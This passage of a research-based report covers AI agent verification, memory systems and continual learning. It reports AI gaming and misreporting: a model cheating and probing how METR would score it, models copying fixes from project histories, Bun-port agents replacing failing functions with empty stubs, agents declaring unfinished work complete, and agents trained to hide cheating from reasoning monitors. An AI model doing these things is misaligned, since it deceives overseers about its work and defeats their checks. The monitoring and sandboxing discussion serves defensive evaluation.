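After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

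The maintainers rejected some of these patches because they failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but others only because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The models had just one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. Newer models may do better.

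METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit counted tests that could reject correct patches, while METR looked for correct patches that the tests had actually rejected. The two results can both be right, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

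An agent that can reach the tests, the answers or the grading program may use them to pass. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In this scaffold, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. In some runs, the model went outside its task to learn how METR would score it.

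| How METR counted runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust. It believes, based on other evidence, that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

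Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants to delegate work, because a passing score is no use if the work isn't done. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data on several long tasks, which makes the estimate very uncertain. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass by any means. Under all three methods, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success.

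METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

Copying an existing solution is a simpler way to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. The coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks but could apparently have solved most of those by itself, since its score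 fell by only 14 points.

The most direct remedy is to keep the verifier out of the agent's reach. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe DSec, a system that limits which files and network connections an agent can use during training. In Jarmak's review pipeline, the scaffold reads the acceptance rules from the project's main version, so an agent can't weaken them in the same change it submits for review. If the rules are missing, the check fails.

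A second model can also monitor the agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Jarmak cites a 2025 study in which this caught substantially more cheating than monitoring the agent's actions alone. But when researchers trained agents heavily to avoid detection, the agents kept cheating and their reasoning no longer showed it. Rerunning an agent until the monitor flags nothing could have a similar effect, because it selects the runs in which the monitor missed something. A person should therefore review any suspicious run. METR also warns that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

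### Work without an adequate check

Nobody can write a test that settles whether certain kinds of work are good. In the damaged lamp case, the scaffold can confirm that the agent refunded $55, but not that its message treated the customer well. Market analyses, legal advice and plans for reorganising a department have the same problem.

A program can often still check part of the work. Jarmak's example is a proposed change to the structure of a database. A parser can check the syntax, and a trial run can show whether all the existing records survive. But it may take an experiment or an expert's judgment to tell whether the change can be safely reversed while other people are using the database.

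Expert review is the most obvious substitute for the remaining part. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, for example, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Reviewers also make mistakes. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, and if those patches were sound, the rejections were wrong. Like METR, teams can hide who did the work and mix in known good work to measure how often reviewers reject it.

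A judge model is cheaper, but a team first has to compare its verdicts with those of experts. The plain rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose an expert and a judge model each pass 90 of 100 reports, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If both had passed 90% of the reports at random, they would have agreed on 82% of them anyway, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

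κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the judge rejected only five of the ten reports that the expert rejected.

A small random sample contains too few rare errors to show reliably how often the judge catches them. If 20 of 1,000 reports are seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak recommends adding extra borderline and defective cases to the sample, then weighting the results to match the real mix. The team has to repeat its comparison of the judge with experts when the judge model, its instructions or the type of work changes. It should also keep sending some ordinary accepted work to experts, because reviewing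 only rejected work can't reveal errors that the judge missed.

A team can also check work against later events, such as whether a code change is still in use after 30 days or whether a customer comes back with the same complaint. Jarmak built the 30-day check into an evaluation system but has not yet run it on live data. These checks come too late to prevent the first mistake, and they cover only work that the team accepted. In the meantime, the judge can pass cases with weak evidence to a person instead of giving a verdict. How often it should do so depends on how the effort of a review compares with the harm of accepting wrong work.

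## Using memory and verification together on long tasks

A test result helps only the session that produced it unless the scaffold records it. In a project that takes many sessions, the agent's memory should record which parts have passed, on which version of the code, and which parts nobody has checked. Checks are just as important to the memory, because without them it fills up with the agent's own claims of success.

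Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted finished work in every run, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. If a scaffold had stored every submission as an example of success, 56% of the examples would have been wrong. If it had stored only work that passed a test suite, and the suite accepted all the right work and 10% of the wrong work, then 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1), or 89%, of the stored examples would have been right. Voyager also checks work before storing it, saving a Minecraft routine only after it passes a check in the game.

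### A coding scaffold, one session at a time

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent on a long project to engineers working in shifts who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A summary of the post, under the same title, lists the failures Anthropic saw. Some agents tried to do everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code without notes. In later sessions, agents saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

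ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes the remedy. On the first run, one agent sets up a list of features, a progress file and a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the code. In each later session, a coding agent makes some progress and leaves the code in a clean state. The scaffold also tests the result with tools such as Puppeteer, which operates a web browser automatically.

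Suppose a team uses a scaffold of this kind to build a web page for monitoring its nightly imports, and the list has 40 features. A session could go like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty context window. It reads the progress notes, the feature list and the latest entries in the version history.
2. The scaffold runs the existing tests before the agent changes anything. If one fails, the fault comes from earlier work, and the agent repairs it or returns to the last version that passed.
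3. The agent picks one unfinished feature, such as a button that restarts a failed import, and writes a test for it. The test should fail at this point, because the button doesn't exist yet.
4. The agent writes the feature, and the scaffold runs all the tests again. Everything else passed in step 2, so a new failure probably comes from this change.
5. If the tests pass, the scaffold saves the new version and marks the feature as passed on that version. If they fail, the feature stays on the list and the agent notes what it tried.
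6. The session ends, and a fresh one begins at step 1.

If the agent could mark features as passed without a test, the list would be no more reliable than the agent's own reports. If each of 40 features reported as finished had a 10% chance of not working, the list would contain four false entries on average, and the agent would have no reason to return to them in later sessions. The tests in step 2 also catch features that worked once and broke later, which the list would still show as done. The version history protects against bad notes because it keeps an unaltered record of each change, even if a model loses details when it rewrites the notes.

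Anthropic later divided the work among a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator, and reports that this scaffold produced complete web applications in sessions of several hours. According to InfoQ (2026), people still have to set the evaluation criteria, calibrate the scores at the start and check the quality of the results.

Parts of a scaffold can also become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which can go out of date as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to the scaffold. A team that changes its model should test whether such additions still help.

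### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's model.

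Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash or leak. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude saved the result as a guide. Agents then determined how long each piece of data in the program has to stay valid and recorded this in a table. These two files were the project's memory, so agents working in separate context windows could all follow the same decisions.

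| Stage | What the agents worked from | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The Zig code | Reviewing agents, then Sumner |
| Translation | The guide, the table and the Zig files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Compilation | A saved list of about 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler and reviewing agents |
| Testing | Saved error messages from failed tests | Bun's test suite and reviewing agents |

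Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents didn't see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice. During compilation and testing, the output of each check became the list of remaining work.

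Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. When the Rust version first ran the suite on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later, 23 failed. The tests gave the agents a precise target that the old program already met. A team building something new would have to create such a target first.

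Sumner's record of the builds shows that all six platforms passed together at least three times before the build he merged, with failures in between. Unstable tests or further changes to the code could explain those failures.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed the procedure when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code interfered with each other's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepts. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests had really run, tried the program himself and compared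 much of the new code with the old.

The port still introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. One came from necessary code placed inside a debugging check. Zig always runs that code, but Rust omits it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. Another came from an agent leaving a placeholder of 64 where the original value was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The whole test suite had passed with both errors in place.

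The 11 days cover the work up to the merge on 14 May, not up to a release. The team then went through 11 rounds of security review and began continuously testing Bun's parsers with generated inputs. In July, the software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, so the new version was already in wide use as part of Claude Code. But he noted in an update that Bun 1.4.0, the first Rust version, was still available only as a test release.

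At Anthropic's list prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and he says the team would never have done it by hand.

Nobody repeated the port with one part removed, so it is unclear how much each part helped. The reviewing agents caught real bugs, but the tests might have caught some of them later. The guide and the table may have saved weeks of rework or very little. An older model might have failed with the same scaffold, or a simpler scaffold might have been enough for this model. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often such a project would fail.

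### MemOp: notes that have to improve results

In the Bun port, a person decided which lessons went into the instructions. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MemOp, that uses a measurement instead. It counts a memory as good only if an agent does better with it than without it.

An agent first attempts a software issue, and a separate model turns the record into a short note about the repository. The agent then attempts the same issue with the note, and the researchers compare the result with attempts without it. Their ten measures cover whether the agent solved the issue, whether it found the relevant files and functions, and how many steps it took. Writing Δᵢ for the change in measure i, they accept the note if

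Δᵢ ≥ 0 for all ten measures, and Δᵢ > 0 for at least one.

A note that led to a solution would still fail if the agent found the right file one step later than before.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the notes for training. Two agents each attempted 100 issues four times, and Claude wrote four notes on each attempt, 3,200 in all. Guo and colleagues first trained small models on 2,796 accepted notes, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for notes that raised the agent's scores. If the accepted notes all came from the 3,200, then 87% passed, and the acceptance rule was less strict than it looks. A useless note can also pass by luck, since the agent may do better on a second attempt anyway.

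The rule applies only during training. Once trained, the model writes a note after each task and starts the next task with it, whether or not the note helps. The table shows the share of issues agents solved when they carried notes from one issue to the next. The figures are averages of four runs on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, whose weaknesses affect every row.

| Writer of the notes | Agent using Devstral Small | Agent using Qwen3-Coder 30B |
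|---|---|---|
| No notes | 39.25% | 33.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 35.75% | 31.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without the acceptance rule | 40.50% | 35.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with MemOp | 42.00% | 36.75% |

The untrained model's notes made both agents worse, but after training, the notes improved their scores by about three points. On 100 issues, a gain of that size could be due to chance. All six combinations of a trained model and an agent did better than the agent without notes, but they were tested on the same 100 issues, so the six results aren't independent.

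The paper's largest gain, 5.25 points, comes from an easier test in which the agent receives a note about its own earlier attempt at the same issue. This is more like a second try than a memory of other work, and the agent without notes had no earlier attempt to draw on. The claim that MemOp lowers the cost per solved issue from about 30 cents to 25 comes from the same test. That figure appears to leave out the cost of the first attempt, which produced the note. It also leaves out the cost of the computer that runs the memory model.

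In the ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, each stage of training alone improved on the agent without notes, and the two together did best. How often the model updated the notes mattered more. When it updated them after every action instead of after every task, the agent's success rate was 12.5 points lower than without notes, and tasks took up to 11.8 times as long. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that frequent rewriting does damage.

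The main experiments don't include a small model trained on all of Claude's notes, both accepted and rejected, so the gain could come partly from imitating a stronger model. But the trained Qwen model's notes worked better than Claude's own, which would rarely happen through imitation alone.

MemOp also helped on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. With Devstral Small, the success rate rose from 39.9% to 43.9% on 99 issues in Java projects, and from 4.7% to 7.8% on 16 tasks that required writing a whole software library. With four runs of each task, the library gain was from three successes to five, too few to mean much.

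### VerMem: verifiers that train the memory and then disappear

MemOp evaluates a whole note by its effect on a later attempt, whereas VerMem, the system introduced in *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluates each change to the memory separately. VerMem maintains a long-term store, the active context and a full history of the current task. The model can add, revise or delete stored entries, or bring them into the context. It can also filter or summarise the context, or restore an earlier part of the history.

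Training on final results alone gives poor feedback about such operations. A model may delete a useful fact and still answer correctly by luck, or store the right fact and fail for another reason. VerMem therefore gives each operation its own credit:

credit = A_local + A_global − c

A_local is the operation's score relative to other operations of the same type. A_global is the score of the whole attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. The penalty c applies when the operation breaks a rule, for example by calling a tool that doesn't exist.

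The scores come from two learned verifiers and a program. The first verifier judges whether an operation was relevant, supported by the evidence and faithful to it. After the task, the second judges whether the evidence fits together and whether the final memory agrees with it. Because both verifiers are learned, they are closer to judge models than to executable tests. The program scores the answer, the recall of supporting facts and efficiency.

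Sun and colleagues trained VerMem only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and tested it on five benchmarks. The table shows how the kind of feedback affected scores on three of them with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns are success rates, and the last is a judge model's score out of 100.

| Feedback during training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | HotpotQA |
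|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer and broken rules only | 40.2% | 33.9% | 53.1 |
| With scores for single operations | 44.7% | 39.8% | 58.3 |
| With scores for whole attempts | 43.3% | 38.0% | 60.2 |
| With both | 46.3% | 43.4% | 62.8 |

The verifiers' feedback raised the average score over all five benchmarks from 41.8 to 48.0, and from 53.6 to 59.9 with Qwen3-4B. Without this feedback, VerMem did about as well as Agentic Memory, the earlier system that also learned its operations by reinforcement learning, so VerMem's larger set of operations gave little or no advantage by itself. On a planning benchmark, though, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.35 points higher without the verifiers.

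The verifiers may not account for all of the gain, because the score for whole attempts also rewards using fewer tokens and recalling facts that HotpotQA's creators had marked as relevant. The version without verifiers received neither signal.

VerMem drops both verifiers once training ends. The trained agent needs no extra calls for checking, but no verifier can catch a bad deletion. The researchers also emptied the memory after every task, so their results cover memory within one long task but don't show whether it would stay accurate across sessions.

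### Counting the help that people give

A success rate doesn't show how much help the agents had. If agents succeed on 80% of a set of day-long tasks, but a person steps in during half of those successes, the agents complete only 40% of the tasks alone.

The Bun port would count as a success with intervention. To learn how much intervention better memory or verification could replace, a team would have to record why people stepped in. A memory could save someone from repeating a requirement, and a test could catch a bug before a person does. Sumner's most important interventions were instead to notice that agents were satisfying the compiler with empty functions and to change what the reviewers looked for.

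### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared all four combinations of memory and verification. The main experiments on MemOp and VerMem include agents without memory, agents with ordinary memory and agents whose memory learned from verification. They don't include verification without memory or a verifier that checks the agent's work during use. The Bun port had only one version, so there was nothing to compare it with.

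Without all four versions, nobody can calculate how much each addition changes the value of the other:

interaction = (both − verification only) − (memory only − neither)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with neither memory nor verification, 55% with memory only and 60% with verification only. If it succeeds on 65% with both, the gains add up and the interaction is zero. At 75%, the interaction is +10 points, as one would expect if verification keeps false records out of the memory and the memory prevents repeated mistakes. At 60%, the interaction is −5 points, and verification alone is the better choice because adding memory to it brings no further gain.

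An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes more tasks than measuring a single gain. If each difference varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two vary independently, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 42 points. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 8 points either way. The team would need about 280 tasks to distinguish a measured interaction of 5 points from zero.

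Four versions may also be too few, because verification both filters what enters the memory and alerts the agent to errors in its current work. To measure these effects separately, the team could compare six versions: no memory, a memory of everything, and a memory of checked work only, each with and without a test of the current work. All six would have to go through the same long sequence of tasks, because a false record does no harm until a later task depends on it.

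## Is written memory a form of learning, or must the weights change?

Fact stores, playbooks and guidelines all keep an agent's experience as text, which a model with fixed weights reads later. Some people doubt that this is learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, treats learning as updating a model's weights. It compares Claude to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

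The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark described below, uses a broader definition. An agent has weights θ and a stored state s, such as its notes, and an update U uses new experience e to change one or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes θ, while written memory changes only s. Either one is continual learning if the agent does better on later work and keeps the useful abilities it had. Written memory can meet this definition, since agents in several of the experiments above did better with it. The open question is whether notes can do as much as changed weights, and above all whether an agent with notes could improve over months in a job as a new employee does.

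### Patel's case that notes are a poor substitute

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models can't learn from experience the way people do. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used the models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He had no way to make a model improve like that, however much he changed its instructions.

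Patel compared written feedback to teaching the saxophone through a series of pupils. Each pupil tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil reads the instructions and tries to play. Patel thinks no pupil would learn this way, however good the instructions became, because playing well depends on many small adjustments that people make by trying and listening.

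Patel also described two problems from his own work. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and told it why, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. And Claude Code, after summarising a long session to save space, would sometimes undo an optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. Neither problem shows that text can't carry what the model learned. The model had picked up Patel's preferences from text in its context window, and a fuller record would have kept the reason for the optimisation. The saxophone argument goes further, implying that no record would be full enough. But it is an analogy with a physical skill, and experiments would have to show how far it applies to editing or office work.

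Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds an argument from what AI companies spend money on. They pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he says would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He accepts that teaching a common skill like browser use once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every small task of this kind.

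In June he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level would take perhaps five to ten years after that.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that the problem is important. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people have a foundation of skills but lack much knowledge, and make up for it by continual learning. He imagined a superintelligent system starting work like a gifted 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. This is a reason to want agents that learn on the job, but it doesn't settle whether the learning has to happen in the weights.

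### The reply that longer contexts and better notes will do

Two people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved sooner. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence it was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that in-context learning is a slightly weaker, shorter-lived version of the learning people do on the job. He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought broad training and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two, possibly just with a longer context,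 and he regards lengthening the context as an engineering problem.

Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase already serves as a written memory of the work. Amodei replied that if a model can read the codebase and skip the six months an employee needs to get to know it, then reading it in the context window has replaced those six months. They differ on how much other work leaves a record like this. Much of what a video editor knows about an audience, for example, isn't in any file. Amodei thinks a model could get this knowledge by studying old edits and viewers' comments and by asking the staff questions. He put the chance at about 50% that within one to three years a model would do as well as an editor with six months in the job.

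The words an employee hears and reads in six months at work would nearly fit in today's largest context windows. The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months is about a thousand working hours, which comes to two million words, or somewhat under three million tokens. The publication Transformer reports that several models can take one to two million tokens. But the estimate leaves out everything else the employee sees and does, and models use very long contexts less reliably than short ones.

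Others think the existing methods only need to improve. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger versions of today's systems to become indistinguishable from human learners, according to Transformer. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and the summaries agents write when their context fills up will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, because newer models use them better. When its author left models an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The ability to use notes well evidently comes from training, so even this approach relies on changes to the weights, though developers make those changes between versions and not in response to one user's experience.

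Patel still regards the problem as unsolved. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he sets out the optimists' case that a large enough context window could make weight updates unnecessary, but complains that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026), published in August, discusses the consequences, such as problems for safety rules that assume training ends before deployment begins.

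### Continual Learning Bench

Much of this dispute rests on personal experience with the tools. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) offers a way to measure how much an agent gains from its own past work. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, using as few exploratory queries as it can. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20 the tables change, so some of what it remembers is no longer true. For each task, two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

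The measure, called gain, compares an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting fresh on every problem. If r̄_exp and r̄_fresh are the two average rewards and r_max is the highest possible average, then

normalised gain = (r̄_exp − r̄_fresh) / (r_max − r̄_fresh)

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code averaged 0.205 on the database questions when it started fresh and 0.551 when it kept its experience. The maximum score is 1, so keeping its experience gave it 0.346 of a possible 0.795 improvement, or 44%. Subtracting the fresh-start score matters because a strong model can score well without learning anything.

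The best system overall was Sonnet 4.6 with the full transcript of its earlier work in the context window, a design MERIT calls full replay. It captured an average of 25.4% of the available improvement across the six tasks. The table gives its average reward per problem, calculated from the published totals.

| Task | Problems | What an agent can discover | Starting fresh | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
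| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates shared by groups of products | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Database questions | 40 | The meaning of tables and columns | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Software changes | 19 | The layout of a codebase | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Disease cohort studies | 20 | How outbreaks develop | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Poker (maximum 9.49) | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 2.64 | 2.83 |

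Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the 25.4%, since the agent captured 71% of the available improvement there. In poker it captured 3%.

The benchmark compared twelve combinations of system and model. The systems were the full transcript; a notepad that the model rewrites as it works; Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant; ACE, with its playbook; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise a long conversation automatically. The table shows the eight combinations that used Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

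| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

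Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true of ACE and of the notepad with these two models, but Mem0 tied with the full transcript on gain. Mem0 scored lower on reward (15.1% against 20.1% on the benchmark's scale) largely because GPT-5.4 did worse in the Mem0 set-up on five of the six tasks even when it started fresh. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a slightly higher gain than the transcript, 9.4% against 6.2%. The intervals in the table also understate the uncertainty, because they leave out the noise in the fresh-start version, which the researchers ran only once for each task and system.

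The best type of memory seems to depend on what the agent has to learn. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than the full transcript on the database questions, where one retrieved fact can settle what a column means. The transcript gained nearly twice as much as Mem0 in spectrum monitoring, where the agent has to combine evidence from many scans. The notepad gave Sonnet 4.6 the highest score of any system in sales forecasting, but in poker it cut the model's winnings from 317 big blinds to 115.

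The researchers also measured the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions separately from the gain on the problems that followed. The first-problem gain shows whether older knowledge carried over, and ACE and the GPT-5.4 transcript had almost none. They improved through repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost much of the benefit when the conditions changed.

Every system in the comparison kept its weights fixed, and the winner also learned from text. The results are therefore evidence against condensing that text, consistent with the earlier findings on repeated rewriting, but not evidence that the weights have to change. The sequences are also much shorter than a real job would be. With 12 to 120 problems, most of the history fits in the context window, which favours the full transcript.

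### The Continual Learning Exam

The Continual Learning Exam, a preprint of October 2026, is closer to an employee's work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. It keeps its notes from one task to the next, while its weights stay fixed.

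The best of 17 agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. When it got feedback and a second attempt after each failure, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the agents.

These scores are weak evidence about learning. An agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four, so the pass rate has to fall from one level to the next even if the agent is learning. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, then 69%, 85% and 70% of the third, fourth and fifth, but it reached those later assignments only in tasks that were going well. The second attempt would also help an agent with no lasting memory. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a matched comparison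 with the notes reset before every task, which they didn't run.

The grading may also be too strict. An assignment has 27 requirements on average and passes only if the grading model accepts all of them. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent and equally common on good and bad work, it would accept a perfect submission with 27 requirements only about 43% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, since disagreements probably cluster on unclear work. Even so, failure to learn can't account for the whole gap between the pass rate and 100%.

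Douglas's prediction has until the end of 2026 to come true. The exam doesn't show that it has come true yet, and because it tested only models with fixed weights, it can't show whether another method has solved the problem.

### Why training on something new can erase something old

An agent could instead learn from experience by changing its weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses old abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers first described it in 1989.

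A model with two weights can show the cause. Suppose it computes w₁a + w₂b from inputs a and b, and it has learned w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. It then trains on a new example in which (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3, and the old inputs (1, 1) now give 4. The weights 3 and −1 would get both examples right, but training on the new example alone leaves w₂ unchanged.

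IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which in this case would lead training to 3 and −1. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Here it would keep w₁ near 1, which would protect the old answer but stop the model from learning the new one. The third remedy adds new weights and leaves the old ones alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by adding a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

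Adapters such as LoRA reduce forgetting but don't prevent it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then measured its score on general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with their own method, which updates just the few memory weights that the new facts use most.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must continually update its approximations of it. They have founded a company to build such agents, and Sequoia is an investment firm, so the claim that forgetting is curable needs independent results.

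### Three ways to change weights during use

Test-time training updates some weights while the model reads. In a simple version, a small memory W learns to produce a value v when it receives a key k, by taking a step against the error:

W ← W − η ∇(Wk − v)²

With W = 0, k = 1, v = 2 and a step size η of 0.25, the first update moves W to 1. If the same pair repeats, the error is smaller and W moves only to 1.5. The memory therefore changes most when the input is surprising. Google's Titans, from December 2024, puts a memory of this general kind beside a core model whose weights stay frozen.

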